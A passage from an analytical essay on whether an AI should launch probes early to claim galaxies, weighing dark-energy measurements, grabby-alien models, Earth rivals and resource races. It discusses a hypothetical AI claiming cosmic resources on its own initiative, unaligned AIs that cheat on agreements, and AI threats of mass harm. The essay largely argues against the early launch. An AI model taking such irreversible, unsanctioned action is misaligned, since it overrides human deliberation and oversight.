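The signal weakened when the team behind the catalogue recalibrated it. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five models of changing dark energy against several data sets and found evidence of change at between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. But the question is still open. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a newer catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also points to change. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the leading theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

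The affectable radius, *R*, shrinks by one light-year a year however dark energy behaves, so dark energy changes the fraction lost each year, 3/*R* with *R* in light-years, only by changing *R*. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Using −0.9 in Ord's equations and keeping his other figures gives a radius of about 19.4 billion light-years and a yearly loss of one part in 6.5 billion. With −1.1, the radius is about 14.3 billion light-years and the yearly loss is one part in 4.8 billion.

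Larger changes would alter the distant future much more. If *w* rose above −1/3 and stayed there, expansion would stop accelerating and no galaxy would move permanently out of reach. If it stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, though at −1.1 this would take more than 100 billion years. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse.

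Wang and colleagues' results favour a *w* that was below −1 in the past and is above it today. If that weakening continued without leading to a collapse, humanity could reach more galaxies than Ord calculated and would lose a smaller fraction each year. But extrapolating is risky. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) argues that the data show a departure from the standard expansion history but do not establish its cause, and the cause will determine what happens over the next hundred billion years.

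Even so, the rate would have to change enormously to justify a launch this decade. A year's delay would lose one part in a million only if *R* were three million light-years, in which case light leaving Earth today would get barely past Andromeda. The recent measurements give no reason to think *R* is that small.

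## Whether alien civilizations would take what humanity leaves

Premise 3 is that rivals, from Earth or from other worlds, may take cosmic resources while humanity waits. The case for launching soon depends heavily on this premise, because the resources lost as stars burn and galaxies recede give an AI almost no reason to hurry. No agreement on Earth could restrain alien rivals.

Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations. But Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that the sky could look just as empty if aliens already controlled almost half the universe.

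### The grabby aliens model

The grabby civilizations model covers civilizations that expand steadily, visibly change the volume they control, and prevent others from arising there. Even if most civilizations die out or stay at home, the few that expand would end up with nearly everything, so the model leaves the others out.

It assumes that lifeless matter has to get through several hard steps to become a civilization. A step is hard if it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times Earth's chance of completing them.

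Earth's history gives a rough idea of *n*. On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps in time, the steps tend to take about equally long, however much they differ in difficulty, and about the same amount of time is left afterward. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, which suggests about twelve hard steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests about four. After some adjustments for applying the rule to whole galaxies, Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

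Humanity seems to have arisen strangely early. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilizations should arise there, long after today. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 percent of advanced life would appear later than humanity, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

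"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" offers an explanation for why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. If expansionist ("grabby") civilizations will soon fill the universe, no civilization can evolve in empty space after that, and humanity's arrival time is unremarkable among those that evolve before then.

Besides *n*, the model requires estimates of how often grabby civilizations appear and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues estimate how often they appear by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilizations begin. This method doesn't require humanity to become grabby. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which is informative even if you never jump.

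Because we see no grabby civilizations in the sky, Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light. Slowly expanding civilizations would be visible long before they arrived, as patches much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones would arrive soon after their light, so few people would see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light are hard to reconcile with seeing none.

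By these estimates, grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

On this model, if the AI carried out its plan to send probes to every reachable galaxy, nearly all the probes would arrive at galaxies already occupied by others. Even 30 million galaxies are only 0.15 percent of the about 20 billion in the affectable universe.

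### Olson's earlier models

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already modelled expanding civilizations without using hard steps. His *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2018) ties their appearance to the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of at least 4.5 billion years for evolution. Olson also uses the date of humanity's appearance to estimate how common expanding civilizations are, but he tries three assumptions about how typical that date is: humanity arrives at the average time, one standard deviation late, or two standard deviations late. Combining these with nine expansion speeds and three histories of how habitable the universe has been gives 81 scenarios.

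In nearly all scenarios, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light-years away to expect to see one civilization that had taken over its galaxy. If such civilizations expand at 90 percent of light speed, the expected number visible is below one, however far astronomers look. The exceptions, in which many civilizations are visible nearby, require humanity to have appeared improbably late and the aliens to expand improbably slowly.

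Olson (2017), in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe*, argues that a more dangerous early universe, with explosions that sterilized whole galaxies, can mean more aliens today. Civilizations that expand early take places where later life could have begun, so holding them back leaves more room for civilizations that start around now.

Olson's and Hanson's models differ on when life should appear, but both place the nearest expanding civilizations enormously far away. This result doesn't depend on the hard steps.

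### What a year's delay costs with neighbours

Suppose that humanity and its neighbours both expand at almost the speed of light, and that they would meet 1 billion light-years from Earth. If humanity leaves a year later, the neighbours get one light-year further before it starts. The two sides then close the remaining gap at equal speed, so the border ends up half a light-year nearer to Earth. As before, a small change in radius changes the volume by three times as much:

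yearly volume loss ≈ 3 × (0.5 / 1 billion) = 1.5 parts in a billion

This is about eight times the loss without rivals. Over a century it comes to 0.000015 percent.

The same calculation works at other speeds. If both sides travelled at half the speed of light, the border would move only a quarter of a light-year, but humanity would also have reached only half as far when they met. The fraction lost each year is about 3/(2*T*), where *T* is the number of years from launch to meeting.

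| Time until the meeting | Loss per year of delay | Loss per century | Loss per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million years | 1 part in 130 million | 0.000075% | 0.75% |
| 1 billion years | 1 part in 670 million | 0.000015% | 0.15% |
| 2 billion years | 1 part in 1.3 billion | 0.0000075% | 0.075% |
| No rivals | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 0.000002% | 0.02% |

The first three rows assume that neighbours surround humanity at equal distances, that everyone travels equally fast, that whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy, and that a human delay doesn't affect when the others set out. Assuming equal distances exaggerates the loss if *T* is the time until the first meeting, since neighbours in other directions will be farther away. Matter is also clumpy, so a small change in how far humanity gets might cross only empty space and lose nothing useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research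 group concerned with conflict and suffering in the long-term future, makes this point in its report *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*.

The conclusion holds even if humanity meets aliens unusually early. In the faster of two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues set out in detail, humanity has a 1 percent chance of meeting them within 6 million years. In that case, delaying by a century would lose humanity 0.0025 percent of its share.

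If humanity has alien neighbours, it would lose a larger fraction of the galaxies it could get by waiting, but a smaller number of them. With a border 1 billion light-years away, humanity would get between 4 and 8 million galaxies, depending on how many small ones are counted, and would lose about one for each century it waited. Without neighbours, it would lose three or four for each year it waited.

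If an AI doesn't know whether there are alien civilizations nearby and values options in proportion to the resources they provide, nearly all the galaxies it expects humanity to get come from the case where there are no aliens. Even if it gives that case only a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expects humanity to reach a border with aliens 1 billion light-years away, the expected loss from each year of delay is about one part in 5 billion of what it expects humanity to get.

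Armstrong's argument for waiting for faster probes also holds, though it is weaker. Near light speed, flying 1 percent faster than planned would push that border out by about 5 million light-years. Humanity would have to leave 10 million years sooner to gain the same distance.

Aliens could justify a launch this decade only if they were almost here. The Center on Long-Term Risk simulated a million possible worlds. The one that best fitted the evidence has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, but the chance that light from any of them reaches Earth in the next century is about one in 20 million.

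### Whether there are any neighbours

The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless rejects Hanson and colleagues' main conclusion. Using a model that also treats humanity as typical of civilizations at its stage, it estimates an 85 percent chance, approximately, that no grabby civilization will ever enter the region humanity can affect.

The disagreement is about what "typical" implies. Humanity looks early only if there are many hard steps and planets around long-lived stars are habitable. But if both were true, a typical civilization would orbit a long-lived star, and humanity doesn't. Anyone who thinks humanity is typical should therefore doubt that both are true. If they aren't, humanity doesn't look early, and there is no need for aliens to explain its timing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Hanson and colleagues miss this because they compare Earth only with similarly short-lived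 planets when counting hard steps, but with all kinds of planets when judging whether humanity is early.

I find this objection convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on an open question in astronomy.

Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, whose planets may be exposed to violent flares and always keep the same side facing the star. When the Center on Long-Term Risk assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, its estimate of the probability that humanity is alone fell to between 40 and 59 percent, depending on whether it also assumed that people would have noticed an alien region in the sky.

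The self-indication assumption, a different rule for reasoning from our own existence, gives almost the opposite answer. It favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, so it makes a universe full of civilizations more likely, limited only by the fact that nobody has arrived here yet. Under this rule, the Center on Long-Term Risk puts the chance of being alone below 0.1 percent.

The rule also strongly favors slow expansion. Olson and Ord (2021) show in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* that it divides the prior probability of each maximum expansion speed by the cube of that speed, because slow expanders leave more room for civilizations like ours. This raises the odds of a top speed of 10 percent of light speed, relative to one of 90 percent, by a factor of 729. Olson and Ord regard this as a prediction that technology could falsify. Building very fast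 probes would count against using the rule in this way, although a search of the sky that finds nobody would also weaken the prediction.

Other researchers think the empty sky needs no special explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that it seems paradoxical only to people overconfident about how often life and intelligence arise. When they include the full uncertainty, they find a large probability of little or no alien life, even using optimistic estimates from the literature. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they put the probability that there is no other civilization in the observable universe at 38 percent before taking the empty sky into account, and higher afterward.

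In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) expect the universe to be either nearly empty or nearly full of technological species. If λ is the rate at which such species appear in vacant places divided by the rate at which they die out, the occupied share settles at λ/(1 + λ). Since λ could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, the share is probably close to 0 or close to 1. They think observation counts against a full universe. They allow that grabby aliens might have filled most of it without reaching us, but note that this fits poorly with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales.

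Alien civilizations might also be hard to see. Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that advanced civilizations would spread through small machines that use little power and avoid attention. He estimates that 10-kilogram probes traveling at 1 percent of light speed could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. If expansion is this hard to see, an empty sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and Hanson and colleagues can no longer use it to estimate how fast civilizations expand.

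That wouldn't change the loss rates in the table, which depend on the time until the meeting. Quiet expanders would also hardly compete with humanity for resources, because a few small probes leave nearly all of a galaxy's matter and starlight unused. Ivliev himself doubts that any old civilization has spread to our part of the galaxy, since no one has found its probes in the Solar System, though he notes that few people have looked.

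### What others would do with the galaxies

A galaxy that another civilization takes may be lost to humanity without being wasted. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) used the self-indication assumption and simulated civilizations spreading at 80 percent of light speed, then compared their arrival times with those of probes from Earth. On average, Earth's probes arrive first in about 5 percent of the space they can reach. If humanity stayed at home, other civilizations would eventually take 64 percent of that 5 percent, and the rest would remain empty.

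Finnveden's 5 percent is far above the 0.15 percent from Hanson's model because it is an average, and the possibility that there are very few civilizations raises that average. At his median estimate of how common civilizations are, Earth gets only 0.5 percent. The 64 percent is more robust, staying between about 50 and 80 percent when he varies his assumptions.

If a unit of space is worth *v* when humans use it and *a* when aliens do, each unit that humanity takes adds *v* − 0.64*a* on average. If aliens would use the space as well as humans, human expansion adds 36 percent as much value as it would if alien use were worthless. The figure is 68 percent if aliens would use it half as well, and 164 percent if they would do as much harm as humans do good.

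Another civilization takes every galaxy that humanity loses at a border by leaving late, so the discount on these galaxies is larger. If alien use is half as valuable as human use, the loss in the table is halved. If the two are equally valuable, leaving late loses no value at the border.

Nobody knows what *a* is. Finnveden suggests that humans are more likely than aliens to share our values, but that the goals of advanced civilizations might converge. Neighbouring civilizations could also trade, which would restore some of the lost options, or fight, which could destroy resources on both sides.

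An AI that literally followed an instruction to preserve human options would ignore *a* and count every galaxy that aliens took as a loss. Many people would not want that. Early expansion could also stop civilizations from ever evolving in the places humanity filled, and the AI was supposed to leave that decision to humanity.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that newcomers may owe something to beings that already exist elsewhere. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. They need not be within reach, since an immense universe would contain such beings somewhere even if our region is empty.

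The host may have norms, as clubs and countries do. Bostrom argues that humanity would have prudential reasons to respect them, because the host might treat us according to how we behave. He argues that we would also have moral reasons, just as a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open should perhaps leave it open, even if strong enough to close it. He recommends building superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen, cooperative and modest in its demands, and warns that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong.

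An AI that rushed to take every star first would be a poor candidate. Bostrom also tentatively suggests that the host cares relatively little about delays in harvesting resources. He expects it to care more about delays that raise the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence, but that risk has passed once an AI is deciding whether to launch.

The argument's weakness is that nobody knows what the host's norms are. They might reserve empty galaxies for species that have yet to evolve, or award them to whoever arrives first. Bostrom lists several ways the host might share out influence, including giving more votes to earlier civilizations and giving one vote per joule of free energy. Either could reward an early claim. He also suggests preserving options to use resources until humanity can learn the host's views or reason about morality as well as the host does, but this leaves open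 whether humanity must take the resources to preserve those options.

Still, the possibility of such norms gives the AI some reason to find out more before it launches. If the border were 1 billion light-years away, investigating for a thousand years would reduce humanity's share by 0.00015 percent.

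## Whether rivals from Earth make early claims necessary

Alien civilizations are probably so far away that a century's delay would hardly move the border where humanity met them. A rival from Earth, however, would start from the same place as everyone else and compete for every star. It might be a state, a company, or an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A head start over such a rival might matter a great deal, even though the date the race begins hardly matters.

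Rivals on Earth, unlike distant aliens, are also close enough to hear an offer, sign a treaty or give in to pressure before anyone launches. Some of these rivals are human. If one country takes a galaxy before another, it stays in human hands, though most people lose their say in it, but humanity loses any galaxy that an unaligned AI takes.

### Two probes and one star

Suppose whichever side reaches a star first keeps it. One side sends a probe from Earth at 90 percent of light speed to a star 90 light-years away, and a rival sends its own ten years later at the same speed. The first probe arrives 100 years after the first launch, and the second arrives after 110. If they are heading for a galaxy 9 million light-years away, the first probe arrives after 10 million years, and the second is still ten years behind. At equal speeds the gap never closes, so the side that launches first gets every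 star.

If both sides wait ten years before launching, neither falls behind, and they gain time to think while together losing about one part in 550 million of the reachable galaxies. If both launch immediately, they split the stars the same way but give up that time to think. Each side may still be tempted to launch, because a side that launches alone takes everything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

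The assumption of equal speeds makes the head start look more valuable than it is. If the early probe flies at a fraction *v*₁ of light speed, and the later probe leaves *L* years afterward at a higher fraction *v*₂, the later probe overtakes at a distance in light-years of

*D* = *L* × *v*₁ × *v*₂ / (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

With a ten-year head start at 90 percent of light speed, this gives:

| Speed of the later probe | Distance at which it overtakes |
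|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | never |
| 90.01% | 81,000 light-years |
| 90.1% | 8,100 light-years |
| 91% | 820 light-years |
| 99% | 99 light-years |

The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so even a probe flying at 90.01 percent of light speed would get there first. Over 10 billion light-years, a speed advantage of roughly one part in a billion makes up for ten years. (The formula ignores the expansion of space, which doesn't change the general picture.)

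But the later probe can't exceed the speed of light. If the early probe flies at 99 percent of light speed, nothing that leaves ten years later can catch it within 990 light-years. At 99.9999 percent, that distance is almost 10 million light-years. A short lead therefore secures distant galaxies only if the early probes are already about as fast as physics allows. Slower early probes would secure some nearby stars, but faster probes launched later might reach the rest first.

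### Letting AIs compete while people think

A society that wants to think before it chooses might not lose to a rival that already knows what it wants. Christiano (2019) gives a reason in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, drawing on an argument by Jessica Taylor. Taylor argued that if an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humans should get 99 percent of the universe.

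Taylor's argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans can gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI in an equal position by using analogous strategies. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, as they can with money and perhaps with a galaxy held in reserve.

Christiano regards the assumption as a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. He worries most that people won't know how to build capable AIs that work for them, and so can't copy a plan that begins with building one. Humans are also fragile, so an AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release a plague, while humans have no equivalent threat. And people want things besides influence over the distant future. If they hold 99 percent of the resources but invest only a tenth of them in that influence, while the AI invests everything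 it has, the AI ends up with nearly 10 percent of the influence. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai added that an AI that respects its users' mistakes may compete badly against one that doesn't.

Christiano's proposal in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* relies on a similar idea. Alice and Bob are rivals who haven't worked out what they want. They could pause their competition while they think, but they would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that might later put one of them ahead. Christiano suggests that they let AIs compete for them instead. The AIs make money, fight if necessary, and keep their owners safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob think, and eventually tell the AIs how to use what the AIs have gained. If the AIs protect them well enough, the competition affects how much each owns but not what each comes to want.

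When a commenter raised the subject, Christiano didn't conclude that this was a reason to launch. It sounds like one, since the AIs could race for the galaxies while people deliberated at home.

The commenter worried that competition would lead people to settle space as fast as possible, and that some ships would go to places where they could never communicate with each other again. Christiano replied that so much subjective time would pass before anyone left the Solar System that humanity's descendants could bargain first. He estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the value, around five times Ord's rate but still tiny. He guessed that speed would at first matter mainly for taking nearby stars under a rule that whoever arrives first owns them. He thought people would probably abandon that rule before they left, and expected strong global coordination before anyone settled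 space.

The distances in the table support Christiano's guess about nearby stars, since a short head start is hard to overcome only close to Earth. The commenter suggested another reason why a lead might not matter much, which is that arrival times might vary by thousands of years if journeys take that long. Suppose each probe's arrival time varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1,000 years. A ten-year head start would then win the race to a given star only 50.3 percent of the time, so someone who launched second would get almost half of the stars.

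The commenter's stronger objection was that biological humans think slowly, so an AI might be ready to launch long before they had finished deliberating. Christiano agreed, and conceded that it might be unrealistic to imagine, as he had, that people would have ten years or more to deliberate, perhaps a generation. His best guess was that some people would take years or decades, and that quick agreements beforehand would keep them from falling far behind. He thought this outcome was more likely than any other he had in mind, but still not very likely.

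One possible agreement would give everyone secure rights in space by committing the parties to respect property, never go to war, and divide the cosmos in a way they could all accept. Christiano doubted that anyone could understand space settlement well enough to fix a fair division in advance. Agreeing on a process for dividing space would be easier and would leave room for surprises.

Christiano also guessed that humanity would lose about 20 percent of the future's value by deliberating badly. Dai put the loss at well over half. At Christiano's rate, a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of the value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced his 20 percent loss by more than one part in two million. Both of Christiano's numbers are guesses, but they would have to be wildly wrong for a century's delay to lose more value than bad deliberation.

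There is still some reason to negotiate early. Alice and Bob are most likely to agree to treat each other well while neither knows who will win. Christiano notes that they lose this opportunity once one of them is far ahead.

### How a race could waste what it wins

Without an agreement, rivals racing to claim cosmic resources might use up much of them in the race. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who travel between "oases" such as stars. At each oasis they gather resources, build new craft called seeds, and send them onward. Nobody enforces property rights, so an oasis belongs to whoever lands first.

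If a colony can produce *N* seeds, and has to launch *A* seeds for one to survive the journey, it can expect *N*/*A* to survive. Suppose *N*/*A* is 1,000 at the front of the expansion. Some colonies there could launch fewer seeds sooner, or send them on faster, more dangerous journeys, and still have descendants. Those descendants would become the new front and face the same pressure, until *N*/*A* fell to 1 and no colony could go faster without dying out. An oasis that might have supported a thousand new colonies would then support only one, because the race would use up the resources for the rest.

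Hanson's reasoning applies to an expansion that has gone on long enough for the fastest settlers to dominate the front. In two versions of the model, he also showed that such settlers should not launch seeds until local growth slows, because a colony that is still growing quickly can send many more seeds if it waits. He suggests that settlers with the values that win these races would stay in the Solar System until economic growth, which has historically tended to speed up, had slowed. If so, an AI that launched during an economic explosion would be leaving too early even if its only goal were to win the race.

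Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction of cosmic resources a race would burn. Dai (2026), in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, offers a toy model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they burn amounts *a* and *b* of what they own, each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending, so the first player ends up with

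0.5 − *a* + *a* / (*a* + *b*)

When each player burns a quarter of a galaxy in the race, neither can do better by burning more or less. They split the prize evenly and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had a whole galaxy, so the race destroys a quarter of the total.

But that proportion depends on the prize being only one galaxy. If they were competing for a billion galaxies, they would burn the one galaxy they started with, about a billionth of the total. To waste a large fraction, they would have to race repeatedly, using what they won in each round to compete in the next. Hanson's settlers do this because they travel in short hops over many generations. As *Space races* points out, probes that make long journeys need few generations, so evolution has less opportunity to favour reckless use of resources.

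Participants in the discussion of Dai's model disagreed about how much of their resources the racers would burn. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that a very small fraction would be enough to send a vast number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would gain little. Dai replied that racers could spend the extra resources on more settlement ships and on warships. Another participant had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy. After looking into the physics, he lowered his confidence to around 30 percent, but stressed how little anyone knows.

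Rivals who want to use the stars for something have a reason to agree on a slower pace, because all of them would end up with more. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that our descendants' treatment of the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His earlier model shows what might happen without that coordination.

### Rivals who don't want a deal

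In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, describes agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips might accept a truce, because it needs material left to make them from. A locust would have no reason to accept a truce or slow down, because burning resources is what it wants to do. It would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster.

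Humans can't copy this strategy without destroying what they hoped to gain. Carlsmith therefore treats locusts as a case where the strategy-stealing assumption fails, and as a harder problem than ordinary waste. He also suspects that agents who reflect less may compete better, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, an agent that never asks whether its plan will cause suffering won't change the plan to prevent it.

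Good intentions need not slow a probe, however, because its instructions weigh next to nothing. If an instruction to build something worthwhile at the end of the journey slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. A civilization that wants happy people in every galaxy can expand as fast as the locusts and start building only when there are no more empty galaxies to reach. Reflecting before the launch would put it at a disadvantage, which is the option-preserving AI's argument for launching first and thinking later.

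A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 percent, and concluded that letting locusts compete freely might lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. Things in space are far apart, so whoever holds a star could defend it with a small fraction of its resources and force an attacker to use far more. But the most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be easy targets. Someone might also be able to cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly light speed and destroy everything in its path.

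The commenter's reply is reassuring about galaxies that humans already hold. But locusts could defend their galaxies just as well, which makes it more important to reach an empty galaxy first. The commenter listed a race to launch probes as a separate danger, because it could disadvantage people who want to reflect.

The case for launching early then depends on whether there will be any locusts. Greenblatt thinks those who will be negotiating are unlikely to have strongly locust-like values. Carlsmith is less sure, because competition might gradually favour agents who value growth for its own sake. He thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent or restrain such agents. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

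Even a rival that isn't a locust can be hard to bargain with. Dai imagines a contest between A and B that at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. If both lose, both get 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning but otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices. If B also passes, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

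B would press the button, because a 60 percent chance of getting 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance is worth 1.5. Knowing this, A would get 1.2 on average from passing, 1.8 on average from pressing the button itself, and a certain 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. A cares whether somebody survives to enjoy the prize, and B gains because it does not care about this.

An option-preserving AI is much more like A than B. If launching early risked a war that could destroy humanity, it would be like pressing the button, and moving first didn't make pressing it a good idea for A. Greenblatt replied that if people solve AI alignment, the contest for long-run resources should be close to a fixed-sum game, in which one side gains only what the other loses, so threats of mutual destruction would matter much less. He allowed for exceptions such as vacuum decay.

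### Whether the race starts inside the Solar System

All this assumes that the rivals are ready to launch at about the same time, but one of them might win before any probe leaves for another star. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition into three stages. Someone could take control of the future by dominating Earth with AI or self-replicating machines. Failing that, someone could dominate the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun. If nobody did either, the competition would move on to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth accounts for about 70 percent of what determines the long-term future, the contest for the Solar System about 30 percent, and the race to other stars almost none.

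Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could launch more probes and stop others from launching. Suppose a rival ignored the Sun's energy and used lasers to send a craft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. The craft would also need the lasers to slow it down on arrival, so someone who dominated the Solar System could block the beam and the craft would fly past.

A head start also matters more in building than in flying. A probe that leaves ten years early stays ten years ahead of an equally fast rival, but a factory network that doubles in size every year is a thousand times as large as one that started ten years later. Stone discusses a plan for a Dyson swarm in which solar panels power the mining that provides material for more panels, and 99 percent of the mining happens in the last four of the plan's 31 years. Stone calculates that four years after this growth begins, the panels would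 cover about 80 times their original area. If the project had started with 500 million dollars, a rival who noticed it then would need 40 billion dollars to catch up.

Forethought similarly warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the Solar System. The advantage is permanent only if the leader keeps others out. Otherwise, the leader's growth slows when it runs short of sunlight or material, and latecomers have a chance to catch up.

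Several people doubted Stone's account. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought Earth might have so much room for growth that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule everyone else, without going to space. It would then be unclear how much difference the contest for the Sun would make. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) explores how the leading country in AI might come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, even without attacking anyone.

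Another critic doubted that there would be a long head start, because no faction with the technology to grow so fast would sit idle for a year while a competitor used it. A third doubted that anyone could keep the project secret, because developing a self-replicating factory quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo. This critic said that today's plans for using materials in space are as far from such a factory as a medieval blacksmith is from a gigafactory.

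Stone estimated that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build, but accepted that this was a subjective guess. The work could take much less time. If a million tonnes of machinery could double every month, it would grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years.

Nobody has built anything like a Dyson swarm, so the 70 and 30 percent figures deserve little weight. But Stone and Davidson have good reasons to think that the important contest will happen within the Solar System. If they are right, sending probes to distant galaxies is a poor defence against rivals on Earth. A rival who dominated Earth or the Sun could stop later launches, pursue probes already on the way to nearby stars, and threaten the people the AI was claiming galaxies for. The AI would have much more reason to stop anyone from monopolizing the Solar System than to claim distant galaxies, and it could try to do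 that without monopolizing the Solar System itself.

### When a rival can't be bound by an agreement

Even an unlikely rival can matter far more than the loss from the expansion of space. Suppose there is a one in a million chance each year that someone will launch, take everything and use it in ways that are worthless to humanity. The expected yearly loss is then 5,500 times the yearly loss from expansion.

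That still wouldn't justify launching now. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 10,000 over a century. In the earlier example of an expansion worth either +10 or −8, waiting that long would still be better if it had more than about a 1 in 40,000 chance of revealing which value was correct. If the risk over the waiting period were 10 percent, that chance would have to be more than about 3 percent. If the risk were above 80 percent, launching now would be better even if waiting were certain to reveal the answer. An AI might face a risk that high if it found a rival's probes fuelled and ready to launch and had no way to stop them.

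The AI's own launch can also start the race it is meant to guard against, because it gives rivals who would have kept an agreement to wait a reason to launch too. With such rivals, offering to wait together protects nearly all the stars and gives everyone time to think. Enforcing the agreement is a separate problem, but enforcement has to last only until the parties settle how to divide space, not for the billions of years that the probes would travel.

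Some rivals can't be bound in this way. A locust would refuse, an unaligned AI might sign and then cheat, and a state might launch in secret before anyone knew to negotiate. Early claims make the most sense against these rivals. Even then, Christiano points out that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. An AI powerful enough to claim every reachable galaxy could probably prevent a weaker rival from launching. It would need to race only against a rival it could neither bargain with nor stop.

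## Whether resources can be claimed and held without deciding their use

Premise 4 is that claiming cosmic resources early prevents the loss, and premise 5 is that claiming them leaves their use undecided. It is hard for both to be fully true, because the kinds of claiming that prevent more of the loss also decide more about the future.

A probe sent to a galaxy can do four things. It can reach the galaxy, which means stopping there in working order. It can keep others out. It can conserve the galaxy's resources, for instance by stopping stars from burning their fuel. And it can use those resources to build cities, computers or whatever else people want. An AI that holds a galaxy in reserve would do as many of the first three as it needed to and leave using the resources for later.

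### What it takes to reach a galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) estimates that six hours of sunlight could launch probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe in their design carries a replicator, the part that lands and copies itself. They assume it weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, partly because an acorn weighs only about a gram. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a very cautious 1980 design that would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

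Nearly all the rest of the probe is fuel for stopping. Magnetic launchers near the Sun, powered by a swarm of mirrors built from the planet Mercury, would accelerate it. The table shows how long the launchers would need all the swarm's power, assuming the swarm turned a third of the Sun's output into useful energy and half of that went into the probes' motion.

| Rocket for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
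|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

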